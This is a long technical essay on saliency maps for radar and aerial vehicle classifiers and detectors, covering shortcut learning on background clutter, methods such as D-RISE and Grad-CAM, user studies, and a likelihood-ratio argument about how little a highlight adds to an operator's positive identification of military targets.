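Saliency maps helped expose this shortcut. Heiligers and Huizing's network was right 97.6% of the time, which gave no hint of a problem, but its maps highlighted the ground for six classes. Such a pattern across many images is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one chip, and researchers can test it by masking. The flaw was already known, however, since the first warnings about MSTAR's clutter had come 14 years earlier.

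Belloni and colleagues made one occlusion map for each class. They aligned all the test chips in the class, slid an 11-by-11-pixel black square across them, and recorded the network's accuracy at each position. For the BRDM-2 and BTR-70, hiding part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than hiding part of the background, a clear sign that the network was using the background as a shortcut.

When the researchers hid all the clutter, accuracy on the 2S1 fell to 4%, even though the map had shown the turret and the front of the vehicle as the most important areas. An analyst would probably find that map reassuring. The two results come from different networks because the map required aligned chips, but both networks had about 98% accuracy. The small square covers less than 1% of a chip, so the network can still use the rest of the clutter when the square hides one patch, but no other part of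 the chip shows the turret when the square covers it.

A map can be faithful and still make the clutter look unimportant. Suppose we divide a chip into 64 cells, ignore the shadow, and find that the vehicle fills 4 of them. Each vehicle cell adds 1.5 to the score for the 2S1 howitzer, and each of the 60 clutter cells adds 0.1, so the vehicle and the clutter contribute 6 points each. But when the software rescales the map, the vehicle cells appear in the strongest red, while the clutter cells, at 7% of that value, appear blue. The operator sees a clean highlight on the howitzer, although half of the score came from the ground. A network that ignored the ground would produce almost the same map.

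Adding up the scores by region, as Li and colleagues do, would show the clutter's share in this example. The share is hard to see from the colours because people notice the strongest cells and don't add up the weak ones. This may be one reason Panati and colleagues' maps suggested that clutter played no role, though their network may also have relied on clutter less.

Some shortcuts are visible on the vehicle itself. Shaya trained networks on all 40 ATRNet-STAR vehicles at a depression angle of 15°, but on only 30 of them at 60°. When tested at 60°, the networks recognised the other ten vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten vehicles as one of the 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the look of a vehicle at 60° had become a clue that it was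 one of the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment counted only labels and did not report confidence scores. The angle changes the bright points on the vehicle as well as its shadow, so a faithful saliency map of one of these errors could highlight only the vehicle.

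## Saliency maps for object detectors in aerial images

In the scene with the howitzer, software had already cropped the image to one vehicle. The program that finds the vehicle is often an object detector, which processes the whole image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Developers also make saliency maps for detectors, but they must first choose which of the detector's many outputs a map should explain.

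### One detection among thousands

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors. YOLOv11 covers an image of 640 by 640 pixels with grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, for small, medium and large objects. The model predicts one box per cell, or 8,400 per image. Each prediction consists of four numbers for the box's position and size and one score per class. The software drops low-confidence boxes and, where several overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident one.

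An operator could ask why a detector labelled an object "howitzer" or why it drew the box in that place and at that width, and the answers may differ. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that versions of LIME and RISE adapted to detectors mainly explain the label and cannot explain the position. ODAM, a gradient method described in *PIEDet* (2026), makes separate maps for the label and the position.

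D-RISE covers both in a single map. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed it from RISE. The program hides random parts of the image, runs the detector again, and compares every new proposal j with the detection t that the user wants to explain:

similarity = IoU(t, j) × cos(t, j) × O(j)

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and O(j) is the detector's estimate that box j contains any object. Some detectors do not produce this estimate, so the formula omits it for them. Each mask's weight is the similarity of its best match, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks. A pixel scores high if the detection tends to remain when that pixel is visible. With the usual 5,000 masks, computing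 a map took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. On similar hardware, an operator with only a minute to decide would not get the map in time.

Multiplying the factors hides which one changed. Suppose one mask leaves the howitzer label intact but shifts the box until its IoU with the original is 0.5. Another leaves the box in place but changes the class probabilities to 37% howitzer and 63% truck, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If O(j) stays at 1, both masks get about the same weight, although only the second would change the identification.

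Gradient methods are much faster but harder to adapt. In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a graduation project at the German Aerospace Center, Ben Hassine (2025) took the gradient of one box's confidence before the software removes overlapping proposals, because that step blocks the gradient. In YOLOv11 each box comes from a single grid cell, so the gradient is zero except in the small area that feeds this cell. The HiResCAM map therefore shrinks to a blob near the middle of the box. The blob's position follows largely from the detector's design, though an operator might find it reassuring. Grad-CAM averages the mostly zero gradient over the whole layer, and its maps were noisy or impossible to interpret. On YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted all objects of similar classes, so an operator looking at a column of vehicles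 could not tell which vehicle the map was meant to explain.

### Why a highlight inside the box adds little

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a saliency map is not redundant for a detector, even though the detector's box already marks the object's location, because detectors also use things outside the box. In their examples, a tap helped the detector find a sink, and ski poles helped it find skis. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (Dreyer, 2023) shows a similar case in which a model used a hurdle to pick out a horse.

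Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether D-RISE could expose such a cue by training YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at a top corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. When they moved the dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants also showed a bright spot in the top left corner. The researchers knew what to look for, as in most tests with planted flaws, but a highlight in an odd place would have given an attentive viewer a reason to investigate.

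A highlight on the object is far less informative, because wrong detections produce it too. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in drone images from Glacier Bay, Alaska. For 125 of the 132 boxes that people had drawn around seals, the strongest pixel in the LayerCAM map fell inside the box. But when the detector mistook a patch of black ice for a seal, with a confidence of 0.58, the maps strongly highlighted the ice. A developer can respond by adding more black ice to the training data, as the researchers recommend. Someone judging a single detection, however, would see a highlight on the object whether the detection was right or wrong.

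The researchers also masked the seals, which lowered the detector's confidence by 0.97 on average, and concluded that the detector relied on the seals rather than their surroundings. The drop shows that the detector needed the seal, but it may have needed the ice as well. The MSTAR network that Belloni and colleagues tested failed on images of the 2S1 howitzer when either the vehicle or the clutter was removed.

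Some developers treat saliency highlights on the object as proof of a sound model. *FireRescue* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps from two detectors on drone images of fire scenes. The improved detector's maps are red on the fire trucks, while the older detector's maps show almost nothing on the trucks it missed. The paper takes this as confirmation that a new component directs the model to the right targets. But a detector that misses a truck has probably responded weakly to it, so the missing highlight may add no information beyond the missed detection.

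The maps are even less useful for small objects. A howitzer about 7 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 35 by 15 pixels at 20 centimetres per pixel. D-RISE usually draws its masks on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each 40 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image. One cell can hide the entire vehicle, so the map cannot separate the turret from the hull. Finer masks need more runs of the detector.

In larger images, a coarse map may miss the object entirely. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, tested maps for a YOLO11 detector on 20 aerial and satellite images, each more than 4,600 pixels long. Half of the objects they wanted to explain were less than about 124 pixels long. The map's strongest pixel fell on an object of the right class in only 25% of cases with RISE and 5% with Grad-CAM, compared with 80% with integrated gradients and 72% with WaFR, their own method,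 which repeatedly subdivides the areas of the image that change the score when hidden. With only 20 images, the difference between the last two is too small to mean much. An operator who saw a RISE highlight beside a vehicle could not tell whether the detector had used the ground there or the map was too coarse.

### Randomizing the weights of three detectors

D-RISE maps became unintelligible when Petsiuk and colleagues randomized the detector's weights, so the maps depend on training. Padmanabhan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for gradient methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on everyday photographs.

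They judged by eye how the maps changed after randomization, using six criteria. A map from a random detector gained a point if, for example, its texture had changed or it highlighted several objects. It lost a point if it looked like the output of an edge detector or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. Meeting any criterion earned one extra point, so the best possible score was 7.

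| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scores support this for guided backpropagation, where the detectors differ by up to six points. With integrated gradients, they differ by only two points, less than the four-point difference between methods on Faster R-CNN.

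Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs. EfficientDet has no ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this detector, and guided backpropagation's good score of 7 there does not show that it is safe to use on a detector with ReLUs.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The scores come from 15 randomly chosen images and the researchers' own visual judgement. EfficientDet's maps turned into noise after randomization and got full marks for it, but noise also scores well in the original tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The paper is also inconsistent about Faster R-CNN. In one passage, all the methods pass because the maps changed, but in others this detector fails because the checkerboard pattern stays as more weights are randomized.

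The label randomization test covered only one detector, a version of SSD trained to find marine debris in sonar images. All four methods gave different maps when the researchers trained it on random labels and inaccurate boxes, although for some objects only the texture and strength of the map differed. The study's main lesson for a buyer is that an attribution method that passes on one detector may fail on another.

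### Roofs and shadows from the air

None of those tests used vehicles seen from above. Ben Hassine trained YOLOv11 on EAGLE, a set of 748 aerial images with resolutions between 5 and 45 centimetres per pixel, in which people had marked 215,986 vehicles. The detector had only two classes, small and large vehicles, so the study is about finding vehicles, not identifying their type.

Maps from D-RISE and two other masking methods mostly highlighted roofs and shadows, for both correct and false detections. In one false detection of a truck, the highlighted areas were white surfaces and shadows that resembled those of real trucks. As with the seals, the maps gave clues to the causes of false detections but looked much the same for correct ones.

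In the study's most useful example, the detector missed a car. D-RISE can explain any box the user draws, including one the detector did not report, and here the map suggested that a building in front of the car had lowered the score. Ben Hassine tested this explanation by blacking out the building in the image, and the detector then found the car with a confidence of 0.51. The result supported the explanation, which the map alone could not have tested, though the black patch might have had other effects on the detector.

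To avoid thousands of runs, Ben Hassine also built a new gradient method. It computes which pixels influence each active grid cell, blurs the result, and adds up the cells' maps, weighted by importance. On three example images, its insertion score minus deletion score was between 0.59 and 0.87, about as good as D-RISE on two images and better on the third. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored between −0.17 and 0.52.

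Three images are too few to rank the methods, and the score has a more serious problem with small objects. The howitzer of 35 by 15 pixels fills about 0.1% of a 640-pixel image. If a map only coloured in the detector's box, the deletion test would remove the whole vehicle almost at once and the confidence would collapse, while the insertion test would restore the vehicle just as quickly. Such a map would probably get close to the best possible score without showing which part of the vehicle mattered. The best methods in the study had deletion scores of 0.01 or less, as expected from any map that ranks the vehicle's pixels first. A fairer test would include the coloured-in box as a control, or remove only pixels inside the box. The study does neither, and it reports no weight randomization test for the new method.

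### Digital Shield and similar proposals

*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef et al., 2026) proposes showing saliency maps to military operators. Its system, Digital Shield, is meant for Saudi aerial surveillance. It combines YOLOv8 with SHAP and recognises 12 classes, including tanks, artillery, soldiers, civilians and civilian vehicles. The detector runs continuously at 35 frames per second, but the system computes a map only when a detection belongs to a high-priority class such as artillery, when the detection is uncertain (for example, a confidence of 0.4 to 0.6), or when the operator asks for one.

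Digital Shield's headline result is a mean average precision of 92.3% across 12 classes. Average precision summarises, for one class, what share of the detections are correct and what share of the objects the detector finds as the confidence threshold varies. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. This figure measures the detector and would be the same without SHAP.

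Al-Omari and colleagues intend the maps to "support operator verification", but they give no evidence that the maps do so. They report no deletion score, randomization test or other check of faithfulness, and they argue that a single number could not capture the quality of an explanation. They leave tests with operators to future work. The paper gives the general formula for Shapley values but does not specify which detector output the map explains, how the software divides the image or what fill value it uses. The caption of its one example of a helpful explanation describes only aircraft with boxes and confidence scores.

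The paper also does not report how long a map takes to compute. If SHAP needs 1,000 runs of the detector, one map would take about half a minute at 35 frames per second, unless the hardware can process several altered images at once.

Two of the proposed uses look doubtful even if the maps are faithful. The first is telling friendly vehicles from hostile ones by highlighting antennas or turret shapes. The detector's 12 classes separate tanks from trucks but not one side's tanks from the other's, so it has no friend-or-foe output for a map to explain. The second is letting operators downgrade or dismiss an alert if the map shows that it rests on shadows or background. That could catch some false alarms, but Ben Hassine's detector also used shadows to find real vehicles, so an operator could dismiss a correct detection because the map accurately showed that it relied on shadows.

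*Enhancing Trust in AI-Powered Situational Awareness Systems for US Army Ground Vehicles*, a set of slides from the contractor Strategic Ai Services, makes a similar proposal. A detector's box does not show which features inside it were important, so the company runs a fast form of occlusion within each box. This could show whether the turret or the hull mattered more, if the vehicle is large enough in the image. But a map confined to the box cannot show whether the detector relied on the ground outside it, and the slides report no tests of faithfulness or tests with operators.

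For Digital Shield, Al-Omari and colleagues suggest measuring how the maps affect operators' accuracy and speed, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy, in ambiguous scenes. Those would be the right measures, particularly if the scenes included wrong detections with convincing highlights.

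## Whether viewers can spot a wrong classification from its map

Proposals such as Digital Shield assume that operators who see a map will catch errors they would otherwise miss, but even a faithful map may not help them. To test the assumption, researchers need to show people a mix of correct and wrong outputs, with and without maps, and measure whether the maps help them tell which outputs are wrong.

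### Suspicion and discrimination

Suppose an operator without maps accepts 90% of a classifier's correct labels and 60% of its wrong ones. With maps, the operator accepts 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Fewer errors get through, but the operator also rejects twice as many correct labels. The operator could have produced both changes without maps by accepting labels less readily, so the drop in accepted errors doesn't show that the maps helped.

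A measure that separates the two effects compares the odds of acceptance:

D = ln[h / (1 − h)] − ln[f / (1 − f)]

Here h is the share of correct labels that the operator accepts, and f is the share of wrong labels they accept. D is zero if h and f are equal, and it rises as the operator gets better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

| Operator | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | D |
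|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 90% | 60% | 1.79 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.79 |
| Better at telling them apart | 90% | 40% | 2.60 |

A general rise in suspicion multiplies the odds for correct and wrong labels by the same factor, so D does not change. In the second row, both odds are multiplied by 4/9, falling from 9 to 4 for correct labels and from 1.5 to 0.67 for wrong ones. D rises only if the operator learns something about individual cases.

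If attacking the wrong vehicle is much worse than letting a howitzer go, the more suspicious operator in the second row may still be preferable to the one in the first. But a commander could get the same effect by telling operators to be stricter, without showing them a map.

### Guessing what a classifier will answer

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to guess how a "robot", a version of ResNet-50, would label photographs. (Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by modelling how a learner will respond to them.) Each person did 150 trials with two possible labels, and the robot had chosen the wrong one in 100 of them. Participants knew that it sometimes made mistakes, but nobody told them whether their guesses were right. Some groups saw saliency maps, made much as RISE maps are,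 and some saw example photographs of the two classes.

In one trial, the robot labelled a barn "flagpole". The map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building, so an attentive viewer might have suspected an error.

People who saw no explanations mostly assumed that the robot would answer as they would have. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its errors. Seeing saliency maps improved predictions of errors by 0.43 log odds but worsened predictions of correct answers by 0.56.

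One of the two labels was always true, so anyone who did not predict an error was predicting a correct answer. The maps therefore lowered the log odds of expecting the robot to be right by 0.56 when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. D changed by −0.56 + 0.43 = −0.13, which is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The maps made people more suspicious in general, and there is no sign that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that maps improve error detection, which is true only if we ignore the cases where the robot was right.

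Another group saw both maps and helpful examples. They predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the errors, and their overall success rate was 55%, compared with 50% for people without explanations. This gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it is right with probability a, then

overall success = a × (share of correct answers predicted) + (1 − a) × (share of errors predicted)

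In the experiment, a was one third. For a classifier that is right 97% of the time, the same rates would give 84% without explanations and 78% with them. The explanations would do more harm than good for any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time. This assumes people would react the same way to a better classifier, but operators who used one every day might learn to trust it more.

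The experiment also differs from targeting because most participants could see that the barn was a barn and only had to guess whether the robot would misclassify it, whereas an operator may not know what the vehicle is. The maps had larger effects, both good and bad, for familiar classes, perhaps because people could judge whether the highlighted parts made sense.

### The pattern across 68 studies

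Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found that the maps helped, 30% found that they hurt, and 70% found no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report all three results, for example for different groups of images. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

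The results differ by task. When people had to judge the classifier, such as by predicting whether it would be right, maps mostly helped if it was wrong, and had no effect or did harm if it was right. When people had to judge the image itself, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis with a classifier's help, maps helped only if the classifier was right.

Müller attributes the contrast to the different purposes that maps serve in the two kinds of task. Maps could also produce roughly the same contrast by making people more suspicious in the first kind and more trusting in the second. But this shift in trust cannot fully explain the contrast, because some of the benefits in image tasks come from studies that used maps to teach people new categories.

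In one medical study in the review, Sayres and colleagues (2019) gave maps to doctors who were grading eye images for damage from diabetes. The maps made the doctors more accurate when the disease was present and less accurate when it was absent. This looks very much like a shift towards seeing disease, and an operator who sees a turret highlighted in red might likewise become readier to see a howitzer.

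Maps can also make people slightly more likely to accept a label. In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, people accepted the classifier's label for 62.3% of everyday photographs when they saw only its confidence, and for 64.3% when they saw a Grad-CAM map. For photographs of dog breeds, acceptance rose from 66.7% to 69.1%. These rates don't measure whether the accepted labels were right. According to Müller, the maps did not make people more accurate on the dog photographs but did make them agree with wrong labels more often.

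Maps can even make people worse at telling right classifications from wrong ones. Cau and colleagues (2023), also in the review, found that people who saw maps of handwritten digits agreed more with the classifier's unconfident answers and less with its confident ones. If the confidence scores were any guide to accuracy, both differences were for the worse. The operator in the scene already has a confidence score of 0.97, and studies that added maps to such scores found mixed results, including some harm.

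### Errors that show up in a map

Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a flaw in the classifier, such as reliance on the background. Professional developers described this use in interviews, and experiments support it. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, for example, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a network that relied on a misleading cue. But the maps did not help them judge networks that were trained on wrongly labelled data, had randomized weights, or received unfamiliar images. In those cases people tended to ignore the maps and go by the labels.

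Maps also failed to help people understand why a network confused similar classes, such as two species of fox. Müller suggests this was because the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong answers. A classifier that calls a BMP-2 a T-72 would probably pose the same problem, since the maps for both labels would highlight a tracked vehicle. An operator could more easily question a label that depends on gravel, if the gravel is bright enough on the map to notice.

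The quality of the map mattered little. Distorted maps usually did no more harm than normal ones, and in one study well-placed highlights led people to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

Research on visual search is more encouraging. Müller cites many older experiments in which correct highlights helped people find targets, for example in luggage or medical images. A highlight could likewise help an analyst find a howitzer in a large aerial image. But the operator in the scene is looking at a crop already centered on the vehicle and needs to identify it.

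Few of the 68 studies resemble military work. At least 62% used laypeople, only about 9% used experts in the subject of the images, and most images showed everyday objects.

### Trust, ability and mathematical scores

Testing people takes time, so developers often rely on users' opinions or on measures such as the deletion score. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether these opinions and measures agree with what people can do with the maps. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and showed each of them maps from one of three methods.

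In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three photographs of one class, each shown with its saliency map. They then estimated how often ResNet-50 identified that class correctly and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. Afterwards they rated their trust in the maps. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical measures, including deletion and insertion.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
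|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Measures on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the methods. People did best with Grad-CAM, though its lead over guided backpropagation in predicting single photographs could be due to chance. The Grad-CAM maps were also easier to relate to the photographs because they were overlaid on them, while the guided backpropagation maps had a plain background. The mathematical measures favoured guided backpropagation, so a developer's choice between the two would depend on which evidence they used.

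Some measures were linked to people's estimates, but not reliably. With LIME, people's estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps had better deletion scores, but less accurate for classes whose maps had better insertion scores. Each group saw maps for only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced these links.

Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomization tests are a strong argument against using it for them, however good its deletion score.

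The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the methods helped. The error rates of 37% to 40% are only a little better than coin tossing, and may be worse than ignoring the maps. ResNet-50 classifies about three in four ImageNet images correctly. If it did as well on these photographs, someone who ignored the maps and always guessed that the model was right would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

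Two studies compared heat maps only with other heat maps, so they can show which kind people use best but not whether people would do just as well with no map. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people 20 heat maps each, five from each of four methods. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) had 16 people with experience of AI compare heat maps in an augmented-reality headset with heat maps on ordinary flat images.

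### Sonar operators looking for mines

The study closest to targeting did include people working without maps. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024) tested operators on images from synthetic aperture sonar, which forms detailed pictures of the seabed from sound echoes, much as SAR does from radar. Mine hunters have to search large areas and tell mines from harmless debris, which can be mentally very demanding, according to *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators*.

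The operators classified objects with different levels of help, from none to an automatic classifier with heat maps. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, apparently an earlier version of the work, lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions. Measuring the first two together makes it possible to tell whether operators became better at distinguishing mines from other objects or just more willing to call something a mine.

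The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they made the operators slower. The trial was small and could have missed a modest improvement, but any benefit would have to make up for the lost time. That delay may matter more on land than at sea, because a howitzer can drive away and a mine on the seabed usually stays where it is.

Tests without operators would not have revealed the delay. *Can we trust this prediction?* (Van Looy, 2025), a master's thesis on mine detection, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on 20 sonar images by visual inspection and by measures that included insertion and deletion. The maps for the more accurate of two networks scored as more faithful and more focused. These scores may help a developer choose a network, but an operator could still be slower with those maps than without them, and no more accurate.

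Half of the operators in Richard and colleagues' study nevertheless saw some use in the heat maps. They may have valued something that the tests did not measure, such as a better sense of how the classifier works. But a navy that only asked its operators for their opinion would not have learned that the maps slowed the work without improving it.

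## What a highlight adds to positive identification

Researchers can find out whether a saliency map helps by running trials with operators. They can also treat the map as evidence and calculate how much it should change an operator's belief that the label is right.

### The likelihood ratio

An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

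LR = P(observation, if the label is right) / P(observation, if the label is wrong)

A ratio above 1 supports the label, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. To update a belief, we express it as odds and multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR

A chance of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4, and odds of 4 convert back to a chance of 4/5.

The numbers in this example and the later ones that build on it are invented. Suppose the operator has studied the image, the "2S1" label and the confidence of 0.97, and puts the chance that the label is right at 0.80. This can be well below 0.97 because the software only compares ten classes with one another. Suppose also that a highlight falls on the vehicle in 95% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing one there multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.95/0.90 = 1.06, from 4 to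 4.2, which raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.81.

If the highlight is off the vehicle, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The odds that the label is right halve from 4 to 2, and the chance that it is right falls from 0.80 to 0.67. For comparison, suppose another check passes 95% of correct labels and only 30% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 labels, of which 800 are right.

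| Observation | Right labels | Wrong labels | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight on the vehicle | 760 | 180 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Highlight off the vehicle | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Other check passed | 760 | 60 | 3.17 | 0.93 |
| Other check failed | 40 | 140 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The map and the other check give the same results for correct labels, so they differ only on wrong ones. A supplier who reports that 95% of correct outputs have a highlight on the vehicle has therefore given only half of the ratio, and the rate for wrong outputs is missing. The harbour seal maps had about the same success rate on real seals, but they also highlighted a patch of ice.

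### Common reassurance and rare warnings

A highlight on the vehicle can only be weak evidence that an output is correct if most wrong outputs have one too. Even if every correct output had one, compared with 90% of wrong outputs, the ratio would be only 1/0.90 = 1.11, and the chance that the output is correct would rise only to 0.82. There is no such limit on how strongly an off-vehicle highlight can count against an output. If it appeared in 1% of correct outputs instead of 5%, the ratio would be 0.1 and the chance would fall to 0.29.

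The size of each change is tied to how often it happens. Before looking at the map, the operator cannot expect it to raise their belief on average, because the possible results have to balance out:

0.94 × 0.81 + 0.06 × 0.67 = 0.80

Because the reassuring result appears in 94 cases out of 100, it can raise confidence in the identification only slightly, while the warning, which appears in the other 6, can lower it much more.

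The Pentagon gives no number for reasonable certainty, but suppose a commander wanted a probability of at least 0.90 that the label is right. A highlight on the vehicle would raise an operator's confidence to that level only if it was already at least 0.895, while the other check would be enough for an operator who started at 0.74.

Testers may find it hard to measure the ratio precisely, because they need many wrong outputs and a good classifier produces few. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about 30 errors on 1,000 test images. If 27 of those errors have a highlight on the vehicle, the true rate for wrong outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. If the rate for correct outputs is 95%, the ratio would then be between 0.98 and 1.28, so testers could not be sure that a highlight on the vehicle supports the label at all.

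### A map that depends only on the image

Some attribution methods, such as guided backpropagation, come close to copying the image. An edge detector is the limiting case, because it makes its map from the image alone. Such a map has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for someone who has already seen the image.

To prove this, call the image x and the program g, so that the map is g(x). The operator has seen x, so both probabilities in the ratio have to take x as given:

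P(map is g(x), if the label is right and the image is x) = 1

P(map is g(x), if the label is wrong and the image is x) = 1

LR = 1/1 = 1

The program produces the same map from x whether the object in the field is a howitzer or a tractor. The result also holds if the program uses the label, because the operator has seen the label too. If the program adds random noise, both probabilities fall below 1, but they stay equal as long as the noise is unrelated to whether the label is right.

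A map that depends on the network can still be informative because the operator does not know how the network behaves. This holds even though a finished network has fixed weights and its map also follows mechanically from the image. A network that relies on the vehicle and one that relies on gravel could produce different maps from the same image, so a map can help the operator tell which kind they have. An image-only map would be the same for both networks.

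The proof also assumes that the operator has taken in everything in the image, which nobody does. A red patch might draw the operator's attention to a gun barrel they had overlooked. The new information would then come from the barrel, which was already in the image, and a zoom button or an edge detector might have helped just as much.

An image-only map can still look informative in a supplier's tests. Suppose half of 1,000 test images are clear and half are blurred, and the map depends only on how clear the image is.

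| Images | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share of maps with a highlight on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear | 475 | 25 | 99%, whether the label is right or wrong |
| 500 blurred | 325 | 175 | 89%, whether the label is right or wrong |

Over all 1,000 images, a highlight appears on the vehicle for 95% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, the same rates as in the first example. The supplier would have measured the ratio of about 1.05 correctly, but it arises only because clear images produce both better labels and neater maps. The operator can already see whether an image is clear. Once they take that into account, the ratio is 1, both for clear images (0.99/0.99) and for unclear ones (0.89/0.89).

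To avoid this mistake, a tester can compare right and wrong labels only among images of similar quality, or run an edge detector through the same test. If the edge detector gets the same ratio as the saliency map, the map probably adds no information about the network.

### What a faithful map could add

A faithful map contains information about the network, so its likelihood ratio can differ from 1 even for someone who has studied the image. It helps the operator judge whether the network is reliable in this case, but it does not provide a separate check of the vehicle itself. Counting the road wheels would, because the 2S1 has seven on each side and the standard MT-LB, a related carrier, has six.

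We can split the 1,000 labels by what the network relied on.

| | Relied on the vehicle | Relied on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 800 | 200 |
| Labels that are right | 85% | 60% |
| Maps that highlight the vehicle | 98% | 78% |

As before, 680 + 120 = 800 labels are right. This map is only partly faithful, because it highlights the vehicle in 78% of the cases where the network relied on the ground. It highlights the vehicle for exactly 95% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones, so the probability that a label is right is again 0.81 when the highlight is on the vehicle and 0.67 when it is off the vehicle.

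A perfectly faithful map would highlight the vehicle only when the network relied on it. The chance that the identification is correct would then rise to 0.85 if the map highlighted the vehicle and fall to 0.60 if it did not. No map of this kind could raise the chance above 0.85, because the network is wrong about the type in 15% of the cases where it relies on the vehicle, as it might be with an inflatable decoy or a similar carrier.

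A perfect map would therefore be much better than the one in the example, but still less useful than the other check, which raised the chance to 0.93. A more detailed map might do better if it showed that the network relied on a feature only the 2S1 has. The operator would have to know that feature, and could then look for it directly in the image.

The meaning of a warning also depends on where the vehicle is. In Shaya's radar tests, the background helped the network in familiar scenes and reduced its accuracy in new ones. If labels based on the ground are right 90% of the time at the test range and labels based on the vehicle are right only 85% of the time, a highlight off the vehicle makes the label slightly more likely to be right there. On unfamiliar ground, the same highlight could be a serious warning. A ratio measured on the supplier's test images may therefore be wrong for the field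 and may understate the value of the warning.

The operator also gains less from the map if the network has already been tested well. Suppose tests show that the network relies on the vehicle in 99% of cases in this terrain, with the same accuracies as in the table. The chance that its identification is correct is then 0.8475 before the operator sees a map, and a perfect map that highlights the vehicle raises it only to 0.85. The map is most informative when little is known about the network, but such a network is a poor choice for targeting.

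### One source counted three times

The label "2S1", the score of 0.97 and the red highlight on the hull all derive from the same class scores, which one network computed from one image from one sensor. An operator may still feel that three separate things agree.

Suppose the operator would have put the chance of a 2S1 at 0.50 without the software, which means odds of 1. The label and its confidence together have a likelihood ratio of 4, which gives the 0.80 in the example. If the operator treats the label, the confidence and the map as three independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 4, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the chance 0.98. The correct calculation counts only what each item adds to the ones before it:

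total LR = LR(label) × LR(confidence, given the label) × LR(map, given both)

With the map's ratio of 1.06, the odds that the label is correct are 4 × 1.06, or about 4.2 to 1, which is an 81% chance. The operator believes the label has about a 2% chance of being wrong, when the chance is 19%.

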